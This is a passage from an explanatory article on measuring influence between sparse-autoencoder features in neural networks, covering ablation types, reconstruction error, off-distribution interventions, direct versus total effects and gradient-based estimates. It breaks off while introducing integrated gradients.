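# Measuring how one learned feature influences another: ablation, intervention and effect sizes such as Cohen's d

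## Features in a neural network and what influence between them means

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what a trained network computes, break the activations in each layer into learned units called features. One feature might be active on plural nouns in a language model, another on genes for DNA repair in a model of cells. To find out which features affect which, researchers run the network on an input, run it again on the same input with one feature switched off, and record how features in later layers change. They repeat this over many inputs and many pairs of features, summarise each pair with an effect size such as Cohen's d (a mean difference divided by a standard deviation), and draw the large effects as arrows in a graph.

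An arrow in such a graph means that changing one feature's value changes another's inside the network. An arrow from a feature labelled "DNA repair" to one labelled "cell cycle" doesn't show whether DNA repair affects the cell cycle in a living cell.

### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Their input is one cell, and the tokens are that cell's genes. Each place in the sequence is called a token position, and the network keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position.

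That vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned for that token, and then goes through a stack of layers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network). Each part takes its input from the vector and adds its output back to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, with $x^{(\ell)}$ for the vector on arrival at layer $\ell$:

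$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The MLP works on each position separately, while attention moves information from one position to another.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer contributes stays there until a later layer cancels it. In Geneformer, which has 18 layers, the last (layer 17) can respond directly to something the first (layer 0) added. So an arrow between distant layers in a feature graph doesn't imply a chain of intermediate steps.

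### How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into features

Individual entries of the residual stream are poor units of analysis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weight matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no axis is special. Researchers therefore train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find better directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary.

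An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $n$ features, the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a score for how well it matches $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list of feature activations $z$. The decoder multiplies each activation $z_i$ by that feature's direction $v_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), then adds the results and a constant vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

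Older SAEs set no hard limit on how many features could be active at once. They kept every positive score and relied on a training penalty to hold the activations down, which also biased every activation towards zero. This bias matters when measuring how much a feature changed, so *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses TopK.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traces influence between the features of Geneformer and scGPT. It uses SAEs with $k = 32$, which have 4,608 features per layer for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT. So at most 32 of the 4,608 features, or about 0.7%, are nonzero at a given position in a given layer of Geneformer.

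The reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder is the SAE's error term, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$. Writing it out gives the decomposition that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build on in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

$$x = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

In Marks and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, the error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. The network may still depend heavily on it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Marks and colleagues therefore keep the error in the calculation, which makes the equation above exact, so rewriting the activation this way doesn't change the network's behaviour. Kendiukhov also keeps the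 error, by adding to the original activation only the change that comes from switching the feature off.

### The forward pass as a causal model

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The input and the weights determine every value computed along the way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe such a system as a deterministic causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. If the dependencies contain no loops, the model has a single solution, which a neural network computes in its forward pass.

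Researchers have every weight in a network, so in an obvious sense, as Geiger and colleagues concede, they already know all the causal facts about it at the lowest level. But a person can't tell from billions of multiplications which features influence which others. An intervention tests this directly by changing one feature and measuring the effect on others.

The standard notation for an intervention is the do-operator. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines $do(X = x)$ as replacing the function that normally produces $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaving every other function unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this differs from conditioning, which selects the cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns. Conditioning on the feature being zero selects sentences without plural nouns, which will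 also differ from the rest in many other ways. The intervention $do(z_i = 0)$ keeps the sentence the same and changes only the feature's activation, $z_i$.

A feature is an unusual variable to intervene on because it is a direction spread over many entries of the activation. Setting $z_i$ to zero means subtracting $z_i v_i$ from the residual stream, which changes many of those entries at once. Geiger and colleagues extend the older definitions of intervention partly to cover such cases.

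The effect of source feature $i$ on target feature $j$ for a single input $s$ is then

$$\Delta_j(s) = z_j\big(s \mid do(z_i = 0)\big) - z_j(s)$$

that is, the target's activation in the ablated run minus its activation in the clean run. Ablation here means replacing the source's activation with zero; other choices are its mean or its value on another input. Marks and colleagues use the same formula with a measure of the network's output in place of $z_j$, such as how much more probable "are" is than "is" as the next word.

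The formula can also measure influence on another feature instead of on an output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, reran the method on Pythia-70M with a layer-3 feature that helps the model continue a numbered list as the target. He found a path from layer-0 features that detect particular numbers, through layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences, to the layer-3 feature. The earlier graph, which had only the model's final prediction as its target, showed no arrows into that layer-3 feature.

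In one respect, causal effects are much easier to measure in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can never observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that this problem disappears for a neural network, because the experimenter can run the same input under both conditions. In their example, a language model given "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The experimenter observes both ratios and can therefore calculate the effect of the change directly.

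### One source and one target on a single sentence

In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers. The features they found include a past-tense feature in layer 8, a plural-noun feature in layer 12 and a linking-verb feature in layer 18 (a linking verb joins a subject to its description, as "were" does in "the keys were rusty"). They did not measure how these features affect each other, so the activations below are invented to show what such a measurement would look like.

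In the input "The old keys were rusty", the source is the plural-noun feature at "keys", and the target is the linking-verb feature at "were".

| Feature and position | Clean run | Ablated run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past tense, layer 8, at "were" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Plural noun, layer 12, at "keys" (source) | 6.0 | 0 (set by hand) | – |
| Linking verb, layer 18, at "were" (target) | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

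The experimenter records all three activations in the clean run. In the ablated run, she subtracts 6.0 times the plural-noun direction from the residual stream at "keys" at layer 12, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. This changes the information about the plural that attention carries from "keys" to "were" somewhere between layers 12 and 18, and the encoder at layer 18 gives the target a lower activation. The raw effect is −1.5, in the target's units.

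The minus sign means that removing the source lowered the target's activation, so the source was supporting the target on this sentence. Most of the activation remained, so the target also depended on other things in this case.

TopK can distort this measurement. The encoder at layer 18 keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so if $k$ other features at that position now score above 2.5, the SAE outputs 0 for the target instead of 2.5. The raw effect becomes −4.0, although the target's underlying score still fell by only 1.5. A feature can also become active in the ablated run without any change in its own score, because another feature dropped out of the top $k$. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) avoids this coupling by replacing TopK, after training, with a fixed threshold applied to each feature separately. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*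 (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposes applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

### From one input to an average

One sentence says little about how two features relate in general. So researchers repeat the pair of runs on $n$ inputs and take the mean:

$$\bar{\Delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \Delta_j(s_m)$$

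Suppose the raw effect is −1.5 on "The old keys were rusty", −0.3 on "The shoes looked new" and 0 on "She was tired". The average effect is −0.6. The third effect is zero because the sentence has no plural noun, so the source is already at zero and ablating it changes nothing. An average over inputs therefore combines how strongly the source acts when it is active with how often it is active.

A feature also has a separate activation at every token position, so researchers have to choose how to combine positions. When all their sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues average the effects at each position across examples. For ordinary text, they first add up the effects over the positions in each sentence and then average over sentences.

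The values −1.5, −0.3 and 0 differ because the input sentences differ, not because of measurement noise. Running the first sentence again would give −1.5 again, apart from hardware rounding. In Pearl's formalism, all the randomness in a causal model comes from its background variables, which are determined outside the model. For a trained network with a finished SAE, the background variable is the input, so the only randomness is in which inputs the researcher picks. A different sample of sentences would give a different average.

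The measured effect also depends on the kind of input, and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't remove that dependence. Kendiukhov measured one pair of DNA-damage features in Geneformer, in layers 0 and 5, on two sets of 200 cells. Cohen's d was −3.84 on cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line, and −1.30 on cells from a mixture of healthy tissues. The network and the SAEs were the same both times, so each figure applies to the pair of features in one population of cells.

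### Where the direction of an arrow comes from

The direction of influence between two features comes from the order of computation, not from the measured difference between two runs. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a parent of another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the output of the second one's mechanism. In a transformer, layer 12 computes its output from the residual stream built up by layers 0 to 11, before layer 18 runs, so nothing in layer 18 can alter layer 12 in the same forward pass. For the same reason, the ablation in layer 12 left the past-tense feature in layer 8 at exactly 5.0 in the invented example, and no ablation in layer 12 could change that feature on any sentence.

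In some models, token position also limits which features can influence which. In a language model that predicts the next word, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a change at "were" cannot affect features at the earlier word "keys". Geneformer was trained to fill in masked genes and its attention runs in both directions, so only the order of the layers limits influence. When a language model generates text, late layers can influence early layers in the next forward pass, because the word the model produces becomes part of the input. An experiment on a single pass doesn't capture this influence.

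Kendiukhov recorded responses only in layers after the source feature's layer, so all 96,892 arrows in his graphs run from an earlier layer to a later one, whatever the features' labels. These include 300 arrows from DNA-damage features to cell-cycle features. He takes their direction as confirmation that the model's layers follow the biological sequence, in which a cell detects damage and then halts its division, but the method guaranteed that direction in advance. A better test would compare how often arrows run from damage to cell cycle with how often they run from cell cycle to damage, given equal opportunity for both.

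Arrows between labels can run both ways. When Kendiukhov merges features that share a biological label, he finds 499 pairs of labels with arrows in each direction and lists them as feedback loops. For example, a repair feature in layer 0 may affect a cell-cycle feature in layer 6, while a different cell-cycle feature in layer 5 affects a different repair feature in layer 11. The labels then form a loop, although no feature affects an earlier layer.

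## Removing, replacing or adding a feature

In the rusty keys example, the experimenter set the plural-noun feature to zero. She could instead have set it to its average value, to its value in another sentence, or to a value above its original 6.0. These interventions can have different effects on the same target.

All of them move the activation along the source feature's direction. If $c$ is the value the experimenter wants feature $i$ to have, the edited activation is

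$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,v_i$$

The formula is simple because the decoder is linear. The feature contributes $z_i v_i$ to the sum, so changing its coefficient to $c$ changes the sum by exactly $(c - z_i)v_i$. The last column of the table shows the edit for the plural-noun feature at "keys", using invented values for the mean, the second sentence and the step sizes.

| Intervention | New value $c$ | Edit to the activation | At "keys", where $z_i = 6.0$ |
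| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-ablation | 0 | $-z_i v_i$ | $-6.0\,v_i$ |
| Mean-ablation | the feature's mean $\bar{z}_i$ over a reference set | $(\bar{z}_i - z_i)\,v_i$ | $-5.9\,v_i$ (mean 0.1) |
| Patching | its value $z_i(s')$ on another input $s'$ | $(z_i(s') - z_i)\,v_i$ | $-6.0\,v_i$ (value 0 in "The old key was rusty") |
| Scaling | $\gamma z_i$ | $(\gamma - 1)\,z_i v_i$ | $+6.0\,v_i$ ($\gamma = 2$) |
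| Steering | $z_i + \alpha$ | $\alpha v_i$ | $+3.0\,v_i$ ($\alpha = 3$) |

Patching replaces a feature's value with its value from a second run. If the two input sentences differ in only one respect, such as "key" instead of "keys", patching changes the feature only by the effect of that difference. Patching from a randomly drawn input is usually called resample ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also covers optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

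Steering adds a fixed amount, whatever the feature's current activation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do interpretability research, uses the form in the table, which adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction. Scaling multiplies the activation by $\gamma$, so it does nothing where the feature is at zero. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies features of image models, uses scaling because one formula then covers the unchanged run ($\gamma = 1$), ablation ($\gamma = 0$) and negative scaling ($\gamma < 0$).

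The same $\alpha$ can produce edits of different sizes. If one feature's direction has length 1 and another's has length 2, steering with $\alpha = 3$ moves the activation twice as far along the second direction. Marks and colleagues avoid this by scaling every direction to length 1.

Ablating a feature that was present shows whether the target depended on it, while steering shows whether adding the feature is enough to change the target. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, adding the plural-noun direction might not change a linking-verb feature in a sentence without a linking verb, even though ablating the direction lowers that feature in sentences that have one. A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary if a second feature has the same effect on the target.

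### Keeping the reconstruction error

There is a more obvious way to ablate a feature: encode the activation, set the feature to zero in the resulting list, decode the list, and put the result back into the network. But the decoder returns only the reconstruction, so this also deletes the SAE's error term. The edit is then

$$x' - x = -z_i v_i - \varepsilon(x)$$

and the ablated run differs from the clean run in two ways. Suppose that deleting the error alone lowers the linking-verb feature from 4.0 to 3.2, and that ablating the plural-noun feature as well lowers it to 1.9. The experimenter would record a raw effect of −2.1, of which −0.8 has nothing to do with plural nouns. *From Activation to Intervention* gives this as the reason for keeping the original activation and adding only the selected feature's change.

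The error matters most in the residual stream, where researchers building single-layer feature graphs usually intervene. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms there severely disrupted Pythia-70M and lowered the best performance any feature circuit could reach. Removing the error terms from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve this, because the error isn't random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. An error that depends systematically on the input can shift a target in the same direction on thousands of inputs.

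An experimenter could also use the reconstruction in both conditions, with and without the feature. Both runs then lack the error, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the effect is measured in a network that performs worse than the original. Keeping the error avoids that problem but has a smaller one. If the SAE captured only part of what the network represents about plurals, the rest may be in the error term, which the ablation doesn't change. The measured effect is therefore that of the feature as the SAE defines it, which may be smaller than the effect of the concept it is labeled with.

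### Positions, step sizes and inactive features

The experimenter has to decide which token positions in a sentence to edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steered features at the last position only, but ablated them at every position except the first. In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zero-ablating one feature at every position except the first raised that probability to 0.403, so the feature had been lowering the probability of the answer.

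Restricting an ablation to the last position can hide an effect completely. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models that Guo and colleagues tested, about a third of the feature-task pairs they had selected had an appreciable estimated effect on the output but showed almost no sign of it at the last position. Nearly all of those features were never active there, so ablating them at that position would have subtracted nothing. They acted at earlier positions, and attention carried the result forward.

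In an image model, where positions are patches of the picture, changing a feature at every position may alter regions that have little to do with it. *From Activation to Intervention* therefore ranks the patches by the feature's activation and edits the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four patches.

Zero-ablation has no effect on an input where the source is inactive throughout, such as "She was tired". The source may still be able to influence the target, but to test this the experimenter has to steer, or patch in a value from an input where the feature is active. When the source is inactive, mean-ablation raises it from zero to its mean, which adds a little of the feature. Averaging the effects of mean-ablation over active and inactive inputs therefore mixes removals with small additions.

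Step size matters because networks aren't linear. Guo and colleagues measured the effects of steering and compared them with a straight-line prediction from the gradient, which is the model's sensitivity to a very small change. For steps scaled to the largest activation they had observed for the feature, the prediction had the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that size, for most pairs, the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half its own magnitude. So an experimenter can't get the effect of a small step by scaling down the effect of a large one.

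### Zero, the mean, or a value from another input

Zero is an odd replacement value for most parts of a network. The output of an attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part), for example, is a vector that is almost never zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for such components and repeats its main experiments with mean-ablation as a check. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal to later layers. If those layers are adapted to a constant vector in a head's output, removing it may disrupt them even when the head contributes nothing specific to the task.

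*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) presents a method that removes the model components that a task doesn't need. To preserve the model's performance, the method had to keep more components with zero-ablation than with mean-ablation.

The argument doesn't apply to sparse features, since nearly all of them are zero at any given position. Mueller likewise considers zero-ablation generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE features. Patching often sets a feature to zero too, since the feature is usually zero on the other input.

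For a feature that is rarely active, the mean is a less natural replacement value than zero. A feature with an activation of 5 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.05, a value it never takes. Replacing its activation with 0.05 or with 0 will give nearly the same result, however. The choice matters more for a feature that is active almost everywhere, because zero is then about as unusual for it as for an attention head's output.

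The effect of mean-ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. *Circuit Breaking* defends mean-ablation on the grounds that the mean is the best single guess at a component's value without seeing the input. But the mean still contains whatever the inputs have in common. Marks and colleagues say that a model with every component set to its average over the task data has information about the task, though not about the specific input. For example, if every sentence in the dataset has a plural subject, the plural-noun feature has a high mean, so mean-ablation leaves most of the plural signal in place.

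Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes an extreme case in which only one prompt in the dataset has a token at a given position, such as the fortieth. The mean at that position is then the prompt's own value, so replacing the value with the mean changes nothing. The paper avoids this by using one constant for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

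Averaging the raw effects of mean-ablation can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose a source feature has activations of 6, 2 and 1 on three inputs. The mean is 3, so mean-ablation changes the feature by −3, +1 and +2. If the target feature changes by a quarter of a unit for every unit of change in the source, the raw effects are −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5, which average to zero. Zero-ablation on the same inputs gives an average effect of −0.75. The source influences the target equally in both experiments, but with mean-ablation you can see this only in the individual effects or their absolute sizes.

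An informal experiment shows how much the baseline can matter. The experimenter trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and picked out a feature that is active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To see which of the layer's attention heads the feature depended on, the experimenter ablated them one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing such a repetition.

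| Attention head | Change in the feature, zero-ablation | Change in the feature, mean-ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature with zero-ablation, but no head does with mean-ablation, where the largest change is an increase in the feature when head 2 is ablated. The two methods sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature, active in parallel phrasing, by about 30% with both.

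The experimenter's explanation was that the network reacted unpredictably because it had never received a head output of exactly zero in training. That may be right, but the mean is also a flawed baseline here because it came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 raises the feature by a similar amount on every sequence, its mean output may still raise it, and mean-ablation would miss the dependence. Replacing the head's output with its output on sequences without a repetition would help decide between the two explanations. The experiment covered one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. It also ablated heads, and zero is a much worse baseline for heads than for SAE features.

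### Activations the network never produces

Even if zero is a normal value for a feature, the edited activation as a whole may not be normal. After the ablation at "keys", the activation lacks the plural-noun feature but still contains everything else the network computed about a plural noun. Perhaps no real sentence produces that combination. The later layers might then respond in a way they never do on real inputs, and the experimenter would record that response as influence between two features.

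Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining values from real inputs can still produce activations outside the region that natural activations occupy. If that region is a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives the patched point $(r, r)$. Both original points are in the disc, but the patched point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside it. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always contain the patched point.

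They also measured the problem in language models, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another set. For all three methods they tried, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. One method replaced the whole activation at layer 25 of Llama-3-8B with its SAE reconstruction. This deletes the error term, so the result doesn't measure how far ablating a single feature moves the activation when the error term is kept.

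Leaving the natural range isn't always harmful. If the later layers ignore the direction of the change, it makes no difference to their output. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show the harmful case. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and the third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The third unit is zero on all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class-B input gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which the network assigns to class A, as intended. But the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, because the other two are zero, and the third unit plays no part in how the network recognises natural class-A inputs.

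To study how often this happens in real models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any of the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway.

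Checking how far the edited activation was from natural ones didn't catch these cases. When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

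A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with every later MLP neuron kept within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. They also applied this check to the original models, without added pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range, and no successful patches of the full activation did.

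That is reassuring only about failures in which individual neurons leave their natural range. On the models with added pathways, the check caught 80–94% of those wrong-mechanism cases, but at most 2.6% of the cases where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Ablating a feature could easily produce the second kind. Liu and Chen also didn't test SAE features, and they looked at the model's answers rather than at intermediate features.

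Interventions found by an optimiser did worse. On the pronoun task, one method trained a direction to change the model's answer. If the added pathways drove neurons out of range, they accounted for 81–100% of that method's successes. An SAE direction is less exposed to this problem because the SAE's training doesn't use the target's response. But a researcher who measures millions of pairs and keeps the largest effects is also searching, and may pick up some artefacts.

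Experimenters can lower the risk by patching in a value from a real input, which keeps the feature within its natural range. A closely matched input also makes the combination with everything else more plausible, but the disc example shows why this is no guarantee. They can also change the feature by a small amount, which keeps the activation near its starting point. When Guo and colleagues steered by a quarter of the typical variation in a feature's score, the gradient estimate matched the measured effect almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.00 in all four models. But a small change shows how sensitive the target is to the source near the source's current value, and removing the source entirely may have a different effect.

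An experimenter can also compare the ablation with an edit of the same length, by subtracting a random vector of length $\lVert z_i v_i \rVert$ at the same positions. If the target changes as much as it did under the ablation, the effect probably comes from disturbing the activation at all, and not from the source feature. Length alone doesn't determine the effect, though. In the example about Turkey, Guo and colleagues also ablated a feature whose removal changed the activation four times as much as the one that raised the probability of "Turkish" to 0.403, and that probability barely moved.

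## Total effects, direct effects and gradient estimates

Switching off one feature usually changes many others between it and the target. In the rusty keys example, the plural-noun feature in layer 12 might affect the linking-verb feature in layer 18 directly or through a feature in layer 15. The raw effect of −1.5 combines all these routes. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold some of the intermediate features at their clean values.

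### The indirect effect in circuit research

Researchers who look for circuits (the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour) usually measure a component's importance by its indirect effect. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, write it as

$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x \mid do(a = a')\big) - m(x)$$

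where $x$ is the input, $a$ is the component, $a'$ is its replacement value, and $m$ is any number the network computes. Often $m$ is a measure of the network's output. If $m$ is a target feature's activation and $a'$ is zero, the indirect effect is the raw effect $\Delta_j(s)$.

The term "indirect effect" can mislead because it comes from mediation analysis, which studies how a change in an input affects an output through something in between. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on "The teacher" and patches in one feature's value from "The teachers". She measures the part of the wording change's effect on $m$ that passes through that feature, so the effect is indirect relative to the input. It is also the feature's total effect, since it includes every route from the feature to $m$. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the term "total effect" for this quantity in *circuit-tracer*,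 a software library for building feature graphs.

### A linear example

Suppose feature A influences feature B, and both influence feature C:

$$B = 0.5A, \qquad C = 0.4A + 0.6B$$

If A is 10, B is 5 and C is 7. Setting A to 0 reduces both B and C to 0, so the total effect of removing A is −7. If the experimenter sets A to 0 but holds B at 5, C falls only to 3, so the direct effect is −4.

The other −3 goes through B. She can measure it separately by leaving A at 10 and setting B to 0, which is the value B takes when A is off. C is then 4, a change of −3. This is a path-specific intervention, because it changes the signal along one path and leaves the other paths unchanged.

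The two parts add up to the total only because the equations are linear. Suppose C has a threshold, so that $C = \max(0,\; 0.4A + 0.6B - 4)$. Its clean value is 3. C falls to 0 whether we remove A altogether, only its direct contribution, or only its contribution through B. All three effects are −3, so the direct and indirect parts sum to −6, twice the total. A statement such as "60% of the effect is direct" may therefore not mean anything in a network with thresholds.

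### Holding intermediates fixed in a network

To hold intermediates fixed in a transformer, the experimenter saves the output of every attention and MLP part between the source and the target during the clean run. In the ablated run she overwrites each of those outputs with the saved one. The only change that reaches the target's layer is then the missing vector $z_i v_i$. At the position where she made the edit, it changes the target's score by

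$$-z_i\,(w_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $w_j$ is the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to target $j$.

The dot product is the same for every input, so you could compute it for all pairs without running the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call this kind of product a virtual weight. They describe a serious problem with it, which is that two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same input, and the weight then has no effect. When they listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

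In the rusty keys example, the direct effect in this sense is exactly zero, because the source is at "keys", the target is at "were", and the experimenter has frozen the attention outputs, which are the only way information moves between positions. She could instead freeze only the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from each other position. Attention would then carry the changed content to "were", and the direct effect could be large. The meaning of "direct" is therefore unclear unless she lists what she held constant.

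It's even less clear what to hold fixed for features of the residual stream. Everything that passes from layer 12 to layer 18 goes through the residual stream at layer 15, so keeping that whole stream at its clean values would remove the whole effect. We could hold only selected features, but the SAE at layer 15 may have its own plural-noun feature, which is active mostly because the vector from layer 12 is still in the stream. Holding that feature at its clean value would put back the information that the ablation removed.

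Experimenters can use partial freezing to find out which layers carry a feature's effect. They suppress the feature while holding the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues used this method to study how a model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "DAG". Features for "Analytics" seemed to act mostly through later features, in layers 13 and above, that promote parts of the acronym. They therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to shrink as the frozen range extended over those layers, because the later features could no longer change.

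In a plain ablation, every later layer recomputes its output from the edited activation. The target's response therefore combines the effects of all routes, and the experimenter can't recover the direct effect from that one run. Kendiukhov's arrows for Geneformer and scGPT show total effects, so they don't distinguish a direct influence from one that passes through other features.

### Estimating many effects from one gradient

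Each run with one feature ablated measures that feature's effect on every later feature, so measuring the effects of all $n$ active features takes about $n$ runs per input. Hanna and colleagues note that this requires a lot of compute even for small models.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from derivatives. It uses the slope of $m$ at the clean value of $a$ and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the replacement value:

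$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect on $m$ of zero-ablating feature $i$ as $-z_i\,\partial m/\partial z_i$. A single backward pass from $m$ computes the derivatives for all features. These derivatives account for every path from the feature to $m$, so the result estimates the total effect. To estimate a direct effect instead, the experimenter treats the chosen intermediates as constants when computing the derivatives.

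The SAE's error term must also be held constant, and Marks and colleagues do this by fixing it at its clean value. If the software lets the error vary as $x - \hat{x}$ and adds it back to the reconstruction, any increase in a feature raises $\hat{x}$ and lowers the error by the same amount, so the derivative is zero for every feature.

One backward pass estimates the effects of all sources on a single $m$, so ranking thousands of features by their effect on one output takes very little compute. A full graph between 1,000 sources and 1,000 targets, however, requires 1,000 backward passes per input, and the experimenter could measure the actual effects with the same number of ablated runs.

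The estimate is exact if the target responds linearly to the source and can be badly wrong otherwise. In the invented cases below, the source is at 10 and the experimenter sets it to 0.

| How the target depends on source $A$ | Clean value | Ablated value | Actual effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: $0.7A$ | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
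| Threshold: $\max(0,\; 0.7A - 4)$ | 3 | 0 | −3 | −7 | −2.8 |
| Saturation: $\min(4,\; 0.7A)$ | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4.2 |
| Suppression: $\max(0,\; 4 - 0.7A)$ | 0 | 4 | +4 | 0 | +4.2 |

The estimate can exceed the target's entire activation when there is a threshold, because the slope doesn't account for the floor at zero. All SAE encoders have some such threshold. In a TopK encoder, the derivative also treats the set of $k$ active features as fixed. When the linking-verb feature's score fell from 4.0 to 2.5, it dropped out of the top $k$ and its activation fell from 4.0 to zero. A derivative could at best have predicted the 1.5 drop in the score.

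Saturation produces the opposite mistake. When the target is at its ceiling, reducing the source slightly has no effect, but removing it completely has a large one. SAE features have no ceiling of their own, but parts of the network that feed them do, such as attention weights, which can't exceed 1. In the suppression case, the source keeps the target off, and a slight reduction is again too small to change that.

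Integrated gradients deal with all three cases by taking the slope at several points between the replacement value and the clean value and averaging:

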